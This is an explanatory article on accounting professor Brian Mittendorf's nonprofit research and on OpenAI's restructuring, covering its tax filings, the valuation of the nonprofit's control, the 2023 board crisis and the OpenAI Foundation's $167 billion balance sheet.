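# Brian Mittendorf, nonprofit accounting and OpenAI's restructuring

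## Mittendorf's work on charities and his public record on OpenAI

Brian Mittendorf is a professor of accounting at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofit organisations. He earned his doctorate there in 2002, taught at the Yale School of Management until 2009 and then returned to Ohio State, where he has held the H.P. Wolfe Chair in Accounting since 2023, according to the curriculum vitae on the university's website. Most of his research is theoretical work on companies, such as when a firm gains by publishing information or how it should deal with a customer who is also a rival. A smaller part concerns charities, and he has explained their finances to the press for years. Ohio State's profile of him lists more than 60 journal articles and four appearances among the *NonProfit Times*'s 50 most influential people in the sector.

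OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. In October 2025 it exchanged those capped interests for ordinary shares. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company, along with a stake that its board chair, Taylor (2025), put at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*.

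Mittendorf is part of this history because he emailed a reporter about OpenAI's tax returns. His point depends on what a US charity is and how much it must disclose to the public.

### What a charity owes and what it publishes

A US charity has no owners, so nobody, including its founders, has a right to its profits or to the assets it builds up. When Elon Musk bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit in February 2025, Jill Horwitz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told Fortune (2025) that no person or business could buy the nonprofit itself, but that it could sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals have sold theirs to commercial chains. The nonprofit's board, not OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had the authority to decide on such a sale, and a deal of this size would also involve state attorneys general and the courts.

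Whatever a charity receives for its assets has to stay in the charitable sector. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, writes that a charity turning into a business usually pays another charity the fair market value of the assets, the price that a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on. When California's nonprofit health insurers became companies in the 1990s, the value they had built up as charities went to new foundations such as the California Endowment, each with a board separate from that of the company that funded it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes those conversions as the precedent that OpenAI's critics had in mind.

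According to an article in ProMarket, a charity needs a court's permission to use existing assets for a different purpose, and the attorney general joins the case as a "necessary party". So a charity might get full value for what it sells and still need a judge's approval before it spends the proceeds on something new.

The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, enforces these duties on the public's behalf because a charity has no shareholders to do it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise OpenAI. But Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer on the American Bar Association's nonprofit committee, told Beaty that regulators care most about how a board reached its decision and will often defer to its judgement, as long as no director stands to gain from the deal. Horwitz described the duty more strictly, saying that when the two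 sides of a joint venture between a charity and a business conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. Both can be right, but together they leave much to the judgement of the directors, who are the first to decide whether a conflict exists.

For everyone else, the main source is Form 990, the annual return that a tax-exempt organisation files with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, and must make public. On it, a charity describes its mission and activities and reports its income, its assets and its spending on programmes, administration and fundraising. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. The information arrives late. Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, on 17 November 2025, nearly three weeks after the company had completed its recapitalisation.

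Federal rules do not require an audit of the figures, either. On its 2022 return, OpenAI's nonprofit reported revenue of $44,485, almost all of it from investments. By the time news outlets reported the figure, private investors were valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Because the nonprofit's revenue was below California's $2 million threshold, OpenAI did not have to give the state audited accounts for that year, according to the CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Showed Revenue of $45,000 Last Year*.

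In another filing, OpenAI stated that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's programme on nonprofit law, took this to mean that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. OpenAI was then valued at $157 billion, half of which is $78.5 billion. That ceiling relied on an inference from one answer on a tax form, and it excluded the value of the nonprofit's legal control of the company. Valuation specialists could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

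Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no minimum annual payout, The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. US law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company and gives it away in grants. A public charity typically has broader support, or does charitable work of its own, as a hospital or university does. Most large private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets every year. If that rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, and the whole $130 billion counted towards it, the foundation would owe about $6.5 billion a year. It would probably have to sell shares to raise the money, since most of its wealth is OpenAI stock.

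### Profit and purpose in the same firm

Mittendorf studied organisations with mixed aims before OpenAI's structure became a public controversy. In *Beyond Profits*, Arya, Mittendorf and Ramanan (2019) examined what they called dual-purpose organisations, which pursue both profit and a social goal. The article appeared in *The Accounting Review* in January 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. It is a theoretical economic analysis of how firms with different aims compete, and particularly of what they choose to disclose.

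The hybrid firm in their analysis values both its profit and the benefit its customers get from what it sells, while an ordinary competitor values only profit. Their main result is that a social goal changes the hybrid firm's reasons to publish or withhold information, and also changes those of its competitors, including those with no social goal. Competitors are affected because anything a company publishes reaches its rivals as well as its investors. Mittendorf had been writing about that side of disclosure since at least 2007.

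Arya and colleagues then asked when a hybrid firm can stay in business, given both effects, and what mix of hybrid and ordinary firms an industry settles into. They found that hybrids can be a lasting part of many industries. They call the mix "endogenous", meaning that it results from the firms' own economic circumstances and doesn't have to be assumed at the start. This is evidence against the idea that a company with a purpose beyond profit must be either a short-lived exception or insincere about that purpose.

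How far does that carry over to OpenAI? Some way, I would have to be cautious to claim more.

OpenAI differs from the paper's hybrid firm in two ways. The firm's social goal is the welfare of its customers, whereas OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity", most of whom buy nothing from it and some of whom may lose their jobs to its products. The firm also values its customers' welfare by definition, but critics dispute whether OpenAI still holds to its social goal. Because the model assumes such a goal, it cannot settle that dispute.

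### Overhead ratios and donor-advised funds

Donors comparing charities often start with the programme ratio, which is programme spending divided by total spending. A charity that spends $10 million in a year, $8 million of it on programmes, has a ratio of 80%. The remaining 20%, for administration and fundraising, is its overhead. Anyone can calculate the ratio from Form 990, but it depends on how the charity classifies its costs. Suppose the $10 million includes a $500,000 mailing that contains both information about a disease and an appeal for donations. If the accountants move that cost from fundraising to programmes, the ratio rises to 85% without any change in what the charity does.

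Many people who run charities think such figures do damage. They argue that the measures are imperfect and often biased, and that charities under pressure to look lean cut back on the fundraising and administration they need. Arya and Mittendorf (2015), in *Career concerns and accounting performance measures in nonprofit organizations*, examined this complaint with a model of nonprofit executives who want to influence how outsiders see them, a motive economists call a career concern. This is a sensible starting point for studying charities because they can't pay managers in shares, as companies do to align managers' interests with those of owners, and so must rely more on executives' concern for their reputations. The effect of a ratio then depends on how executives behave when they know that donors are watching it, which is a separate matter from its accuracy.

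Mittendorf has also written for people who run charities about overhead. His curriculum vitae lists two pieces in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, "Moving Beyond Overhead" from 2023 and a 2022 piece on whether a nonprofit should make the "100 percent promise". A nonprofit that makes this promise pledges that every dollar from the public will go to programmes, because another funder covers the overhead.

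Donors could instead judge charities by their impact, meaning the good they do, but Nonprofit Quarterly has published an argument for caution. Impact may be more relevant than a spending ratio, but it is harder to measure reliably. In business accounting, some critics blamed a loss of reliability for valuation problems and even for helping to bring on the financial crisis. Ratios also let donors roughly compare charities of many types and sizes, which impact measures seldom do. For example, a food bank can count meals and a laboratory can count discoveries, but there is no common unit for comparing the two.

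His other main interest among charities is donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which charities should get the money. The sponsors are public charities, so the 5% rule does not apply to them, and their tax returns give totals without showing what happens in each account. In 2018 Mittendorf published "We Need Donor Advised Fund Sponsors to Unleash Their Data" in *Philanthropy Daily*. The next year he wrote that a lawsuit against Fidelity reflected growing concern about the boom in these funds. He and Helen Flannery have since studied what sponsors' language reveals about their priorities and where the money goes. The paper's title begins "Charitable Objectives or Donor Interests?", and critics ask a similar question about the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose fortunes depend on one company.

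In 2022 Mittendorf, Arya and Ramanan published a paper on stock donations by corporate insiders and how these donations affect share markets. In March of that year, they also sent US securities regulators a comment on a proposed insider-trading rule.

In September 2016, during Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, Mittendorf wrote an article for *The Conversation* on what the Clinton charities did and where their money went. The same month he told a reporter that interest in the Clintons' foundation might come from its highly public nature, according to the press record on ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts. He seemed to attribute the attention more to the people behind the charity than to the race for the nomination. Concerns about conflicts of interest went back at least to Clinton's appointment as secretary of state, when the foundation signed an agreement governing its activities.

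### His comment on OpenAI

Searches for Mittendorf's name together with OpenAI's turn up one public statement. His CV, whose latest entries date from about 2023, lists no article on the company.

The statement appeared in an Associated Press story on 25 March 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). The foundation had promised the day before to give away $1 billion over the following year, and Beaty compared the pledge with figures from its tax returns. The nonprofit listed expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up its for-profit arm. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants.

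On those figures alone, OpenAI looks like a laboratory that nearly closed in 2019 and later became a modest grant-maker with almost no donors. Mittendorf cautioned that the forms were not well suited to showing what OpenAI did or how far its work served its charitable mission. He wrote in his email that people tend to focus on the finances and ask, "Is the immense value creation being used to further a charitable objective?" He thought it equally important to ask "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned".

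The first of these is at least partly a matter for accountants, who can add up grants, value a stake and compare the two. They have very little information for judging the second. A programme ratio calculated from the 2024 return would cover the nonprofit's own spending but not ChatGPT, although Taylor wrote that OpenAI would advance its mission through the business as well as the foundation. If the business is part of how the charity does its work, a large grant budget cannot show that the charity is doing it well.

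The article in ProMarket gives a legal reason to take the product seriously. It objected to an earlier restructuring proposal because the nonprofit's primary purpose was to control how OpenAI developed AI. It argued that turning the nonprofit into a very rich grant-maker would abandon that purpose, even if it did a lot of good. Mittendorf makes no such legal claim in his email. In his quoted remarks, he does not say whether OpenAI passes either test, or give an opinion on the price of the nonprofit's stake or the attorneys general's decision. The reporter, Beaty, notes that Musk has raised the same question in his lawsuit against OpenAI, but that comparison is Beaty's and does not show that Mittendorf supports Musk's case.

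The written parts of Form 990 offer some evidence about the product, or at least about OpenAI's intentions for it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in the return for 2024. It had previously described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The removal does not establish a breach of duty. Steinberg had said in 2024 that a charity's plans may change as long as it reports the changes on its returns, though he was speaking of plans rather than a change to the mission.

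## 2019 to May 2025: nonprofit control and the price of giving it up

OpenAI's nonprofit raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A charity has no shares to sell, so the board moved the operating business into a new for-profit arm that could take investors' money.

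### How the capped-profit structure worked

The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top. It owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and early investors held interests. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners mostly supply money. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the partnership's subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft invested. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) describe this chain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The chain let the nonprofit's board direct every entity below it, however much of the profit belonged to other people.

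Investors had no say in who sat on that board. The directors elected and removed one another, as *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains. OpenAI (2019) promised that only a minority of directors would hold financial stakes in the partnership at any time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. In the investment documents, OpenAI warned that it might never make a profit and advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

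Investors and employees had first claim on profits, up to a cap that OpenAI negotiated with each of them. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment. TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who puts in $10 million and can take out at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million. For first-round investors, the cap therefore mattered only if they earned more than 100 times what they put in, which few investments ever return.

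How soon the nonprofit could expect this money depends on contracts OpenAI has not published. Chan Loui told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's cap was also 100 times its investment, which would be $1 trillion on $10 billion. But Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. With a cap of nine times, a $10 billion investment could return at most $90 billion, and the nonprofit's right to the excess would be worth far more than with a cap of 100 times.

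The nonprofit also had a claim on the technology. Chan Loui explained that Microsoft and the other investors would have no right to AGI or the profits from it, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This gave Microsoft a reason to argue that OpenAI had not yet reached it, while the nonprofit had a reason to argue the opposite.

### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 the board used its most important power, firing the chief executive, but had to back down within five days. Its six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November the board told Altman, on a video call that did not include Brockman, that he was being removed as chief executive and as a director. It announced that he had not been "consistently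 candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, heard only moments beforehand.

No investor had the legal power to overrule the directors. In Fried and Reiter's account, Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital instead pressed for Altman's return, and when the board refused, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, signed it too. An executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and only D'Angelo remained of the directors who had dismissed him.

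The directors kept the same legal rights throughout, but they could not make anyone stay. Without its researchers, the company they controlled would have been worth little to the mission or to investors. The nonprofit also had no staff of its own to take its side, because all its employees had moved to the for-profit in 2019, where many held a share of future profits. OpenAI's lawyers later denied that staff had backed Altman for the money.

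Legal scholars disagree about whether the directors did anything wrong. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the directors had acted responsibly if, as it seemed, they could no longer supervise their chief executive. In 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner and McCauley both testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, which fits that view (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fried and Reiter blame the governance design. In their view, directors who answer to nobody nearly wiped out the investors and also set back their own cause, since Altman stayed while Sutskever and other safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors. The claim that the directors hurt their own cause is weaker than the claim about investors, because the departures came later and may have had other causes, and Fried and Reiter themselves allow that the directors may not have acted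 over safety at all.

The crisis made the value of the nonprofit's control harder to judge. That control looks less valuable than it did on paper because the board could use it only by risking the whole company, but investors still wanted it removed.

### The plan of December 2024

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on condition that it change its structure within two years. Transformer reported that OpenAI would otherwise have to repay them with 9% interest. A $40 billion round followed in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. Chan Loui wrote in ProMarket that OpenAI might have to return $20 billion of it unless it restructured by the end of that year.

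OpenAI published its plan between the two rounds, on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation at a "fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". It would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would therefore give up its power to appoint the board and its claim on profits above the caps in return for a minority shareholding.

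Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. OpenAI's existing board had to put the mission first. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded charity alongside the company would give the company room to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

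### What the nonprofit had to sell

Someone had to identify the nonprofit's rights before anyone could pay it fair market value for them. In 2024 Beaty listed patents, products and licences among the things the nonprofit might own.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the following May in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the charitable assets were mainly two financial interests in the for-profit. One was the right to profits above the caps. The other was a capped stake that the nonprofit had received in 2019 in exchange for the assets it moved into the for-profit, at a price based on an independent valuation. If they were right, the nonprofit had already sold much of its early technology and had some claim on profits below the caps as well as above them.

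Control had value, although it does not appear on the lawyers' list. The right to appoint directors lets its holder determine what the company does, including whether it tries to make a profit at all, while a right to profits determines only how much money its holder receives. In ordinary takeovers, buyers pay extra per share for a controlling block because they can then change the management and strategy. OpenAI's investors stood to gain something more unusual, the removal of a board that could lawfully disregard them. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that this change would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors.

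Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to receive a separate payment for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, thought it did not. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz thought the law required compensation for everything of value the nonprofit lost, including control. Chan Loui also understood that the nonprofit's lawyers accepted the idea of a control premium, though nobody had settled the amount.

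Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October 2024, according to Delaware News (2025). Jennings told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she would examine whether the deal impaired the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets, whether the new company would keep to that purpose, and whether the directors were doing their duty. The deal would also have to meet Delaware's "entire fairness" test, which covers both the price and how the parties reached it. The test mattered because the nonprofit's board included Altman, who ran the business on the other side of the deal.

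### From $30 billion to $97.4 billion

The lowest figures came from press reports about OpenAI's intentions. In October 2024 The Information reported that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. By January the Financial Times was reporting around $30 billion. The $37.5 billion figure is probably a quarter of OpenAI's value before it received $6.6 billion in new investment, which was about $150 billion. A quarter of its $157 billion valuation after the investment is about $39 billion. Calling a quarter fair assumes that it covers both the nonprofit's claim on profits and its control. The reports gave no breakdown, so readers couldn't check this.

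Chan Loui's reading of the tax filing implies that the nonprofit's stake was worth at most $78.5 billion, half of OpenAI's valuation. That figure excludes the value of control and counts a dollar of the nonprofit's profits as equal to a dollar of the investors', although the nonprofit would receive much of its money last.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours, showed how much the order of payment matters. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion in profits and the investors and staff had first claim on all of it, the nonprofit's right to the excess would be worth nothing. If OpenAI instead had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the investors' capped share would be comparatively small, so the nonprofit's right would be worth roughly 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. That is more than six times what investors thought the whole company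 was worth, so they evidently did not believe in such odds. But a small change in the chance of an enormous success could move the fair price of the nonprofit's right by tens of billions of dollars.

Both the $39 billion and the $78.5 billion are based on the price in an investment round, which does not measure the value of the charity's control. The investors bought a share of profits with no power to appoint directors. They also bought on a promise that OpenAI would restructure, so the $157 billion valuation may already have included some of what they expected to gain when the nonprofit gave up control.

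One way to fill the gap is to add a control premium. Wiblin and Chan Loui mentioned 20% to 40%. Obsolete gave a usual range of 20% to 30% and an upper limit of 70%, applied these to a $300 billion company and arrived at $60 billion to $210 billion for control alone. Chan Loui assumed that the premium was a percentage of the price of the shares, which gives a much smaller sum if the nonprofit is selling only a part of the company. The choice of base matters more than the choice of percentage:

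| What the premium is a percentage of | Value | Premium at 20% | Premium at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the company | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Half of the company | $78.5 billion | $15.7 billion | $31.4 billion |
| The whole company, October 2024 | $157 billion | $31.4 billion | $62.8 billion |
| The whole company, April 2025 | $300 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion |

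The larger bases can be defended because the nonprofit controlled the whole company, not just the part whose profits it would receive. The argument against them is that nobody was going to buy that control under OpenAI's plan. Chan Loui pointed out that control might end up spread among many shareholders, none with a majority, and no investor pays a full premium for a small fraction of it.

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI and its claim on profits above the caps. They promised to match any higher bid. The offer was 62% of the October valuation and 32% of the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing with new investors. Altman publicly rejected the offer. Chan Loui told Goldman (2025, *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*) that the bid "sets a floor", because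 a board that accepted less would have to explain why the assets were worth less or what it was getting that was better.

The bid is better evidence of value than the other figures in one respect, because somebody was offering to pay for control. But Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI, so he could gain from disrupting its fundraising even if he never bought anything. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham. A charity's board could also have good reason to refuse the highest bidder if it doubted that the buyer would serve the mission, and a minimum price is useful only if the nonprofit should be selling at all.

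### The case that no price was enough

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars, AI researchers and nonprofit organisations asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. Their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), argued that a fair price was not the main issue. The signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The signatories began with the nonprofit's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, but OpenAI's charter also commits it to stop competing and help another careful project that gets close first. They then cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, which held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. An action that clearly threatens the purpose is outside the charity's powers, even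 if disinterested directors approve it. The signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AI company was such an action, because no amount of money would buy the nonprofit the same influence over AGI again. They compared it to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate company. By their account, the court found that even a premium for control would not make up for losing it. But a Pennsylvania ruling does not bind Delaware or California, and the Hershey trust, which pays for a school, has a different relationship to a chocolate maker than OpenAI's nonprofit has to AI.

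Wiblin argued for the same conclusion on practical grounds. Foundations that try to influence AI from outside have found it hard to spend more than a few billion dollars well, so even an enormous endowment might buy less influence than a direct say in the company's decisions. This is persuasive if the nonprofit's directors could steer the company. After November 2023 there was reason to doubt that they could, and Chan Loui told Transformer that perhaps the best the nonprofit could do was to "take the money and run". The signatories answered that a weak board needs more independence, staff and information, and that the attorneys general could insist on all three. Under the December plan, the attorneys general would lose their power to enforce the mission against whoever was building AGI, and only shareholders could sue over how the company balanced its interests.

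The advocacy group Public Citizen said in *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* that OpenAI's nonprofit had already stopped acting as a charity and that any payment should go to a new one.

OpenAI argued that its mission would fail without more capital. Its lawyers told California that GPT-3 (2020) had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018). Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because of its structure, and that if it fell behind, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable mission. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, had promised in 2024 that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit". It is unclear from his wording whether "stake" included control.

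Chan Loui considered whether OpenAI's need for capital could meet the test of cy pres, a legal doctrine that lets a court change a charity's purpose only when the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. OpenAI could argue that its purpose had become impracticable because investors would not fund it. But she wrote in ProMarket that the purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that the nonprofit could still pursue it more slowly and without being first. OpenAI appeared to hold that it didn't need a court's permission under cy pres because it was changing its activities, not its purpose.

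OpenAI did need money, as the conditions on $26.6 billion of investment show, but it never explained why raising it required the nonprofit to give up control. Its complaint about fundraising was mostly that capped interests were unfamiliar and hard to understand, and a company can replace those with ordinary shares while a charity continues to appoint the company's directors. The signatories of the open letter made this objection in April. On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced much the same arrangement, in which the nonprofit would keep control and the profit caps would still be removed.

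Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told California that a valuation based on a change of control was unnecessary because control would not change. That left the price of control unsettled. The nonprofit still had to exchange its claim on profits above the caps for shares, and someone had to decide how many it should receive.

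## May 2025 to December 2026: the new structure, the foundation's stake and its power

OpenAI decided on 5 May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Musk's bid may also have influenced the decision. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites that report and argues that, if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, such powers would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

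### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares, a stake worth $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported.

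The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting value of $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares it issues.

The foundation's new stake is better than the nonprofit's old one if OpenAI does moderately well, but may be much worse if OpenAI does spectacularly well. The old stake was only about 2%, according to press reports from 2023, but the nonprofit was also entitled to all profit above the caps. The foundation's share of that profit is now about 26%, plus whatever the warrant adds. Outsiders cannot calculate how well OpenAI would have to do for the old stake to be worth more, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the caps nor the number of shares under the warrant.

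Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California's attorney general agreed not to object, relying on information from OpenAI that included a statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement contains a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

The foundation gave up more than money. Not For Private Gain points out that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and that the foundation can now influence AGI only by choosing directors and intervening on safety.

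### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The conditions are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware's are nearly identical. The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it keeps them, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. The foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, but it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general can't veto the change but has time to go to court.

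The company must have the same mission as the foundation. On safety and security, its directors must consider only that mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they can balance the two, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. The safety and security rule covers a decision to release a model that could help hackers, but probably not a decision to lobby against an AI law. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover such lobbying.

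Much therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security", a phrase the memorandum leaves largely undefined. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board has a right of approval over the company's actions in this area, and can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the foundation and the company set out the details of the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither.

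Several conditions aim to give the foundation some independence. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. The company must provide staff, research and technology to the foundation free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

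The attorneys general can spot a breach of these promises, such as a missing report or director, far more easily than they can prove that a charity's directors breached their general duties. California can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

### From $14 million to $167 billion

The nonprofit's tax returns changed more than its legal position did. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 describes a small charity with $14.1 million in cash and few other assets. The New York Times obtained the next return and on 1 December 2026 published an article about it, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). According to the Times, the foundation had more net assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

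| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity in the company | $0 | $140.2 billion |
| Rights to further shares | none | $26.8 billion |
| Net assets | $14.0 million | about $167 billion |
| Grants during the year | $7.6 million | about $41 million |

The 12,000-fold increase overstates how much richer the nonprofit became in a year, because its 2024 return put no value on its stake in the for-profit entities. OpenAI wrote on the return that the nonprofit controlled those entities and held an interest in them, but entered zero on every line for investments. Form 990 covers only the organisation that files it and excludes the assets of companies it controls. A charity must still report its interest in such a company, but at the amount in its books, which can be far below what a buyer would pay.

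Several factors probably explain why that amount was so low. The nonprofit had largely developed the assets behind its 2019 stake itself, and accountants usually assign little or no value to internally developed technology. If they later adjusted the stake for the nonprofit's share of the company's losses, its recorded value could have fallen to zero. The right to profits above the caps was even harder to record, because it would pay nothing until profits passed them. The zero is still a little surprising, given the independent valuation that OpenAI's lawyers had cited for the 2019 stake.

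The recapitalisation replaced these interests with ordinary shares, which accountants can value from the price investors pay for similar shares. Form 990 lets a charity report shares that are not publicly traded at cost or at year-end market value. OpenAI probably used market value. If the foundation still owned 26%, a stake of $140.2 billion implies a company worth about $539 billion. The increase from $500 billion in October is too large to come from rounding.

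The $26.8 billion figure for the warrant is less certain. The warrant pays out only after a tenfold rise, so it has no obvious market price, and its value depends on an estimate of how likely that rise is. For example, a 10% chance of receiving shares worth $268 billion in today's money is worth $26.8 billion, while a 5% chance is worth half that.

The two amounts add up to the whole $167 billion, leaving no separate value for the Class N shares. In early 2025, lawyers and analysts had argued over whether control of OpenAI was worth tens of billions of dollars. The foundation's reported balance sheet seems to give that control no value beyond that of the ordinary shares.

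The foundation also cannot spend $167 billion. It cannot use the warrant until the share price has risen tenfold. It could sell ordinary shares, but OpenAI was still a private company, and selling a large part of the stake at once would probably push down the price. If the value of the equity fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, some 340 times the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. Its giving that year equaled about 0.025% of $167 billion.

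In 2025 the money went to 208 US nonprofits for purposes such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Since the nonprofit began the year with only $14 million, it must have obtained more cash or left some of the grants to pay later. Giving then sped up. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese summary of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). One billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion. The 5% minimum for private foundations does not apply, because the foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

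### How far the foundation can bind the company

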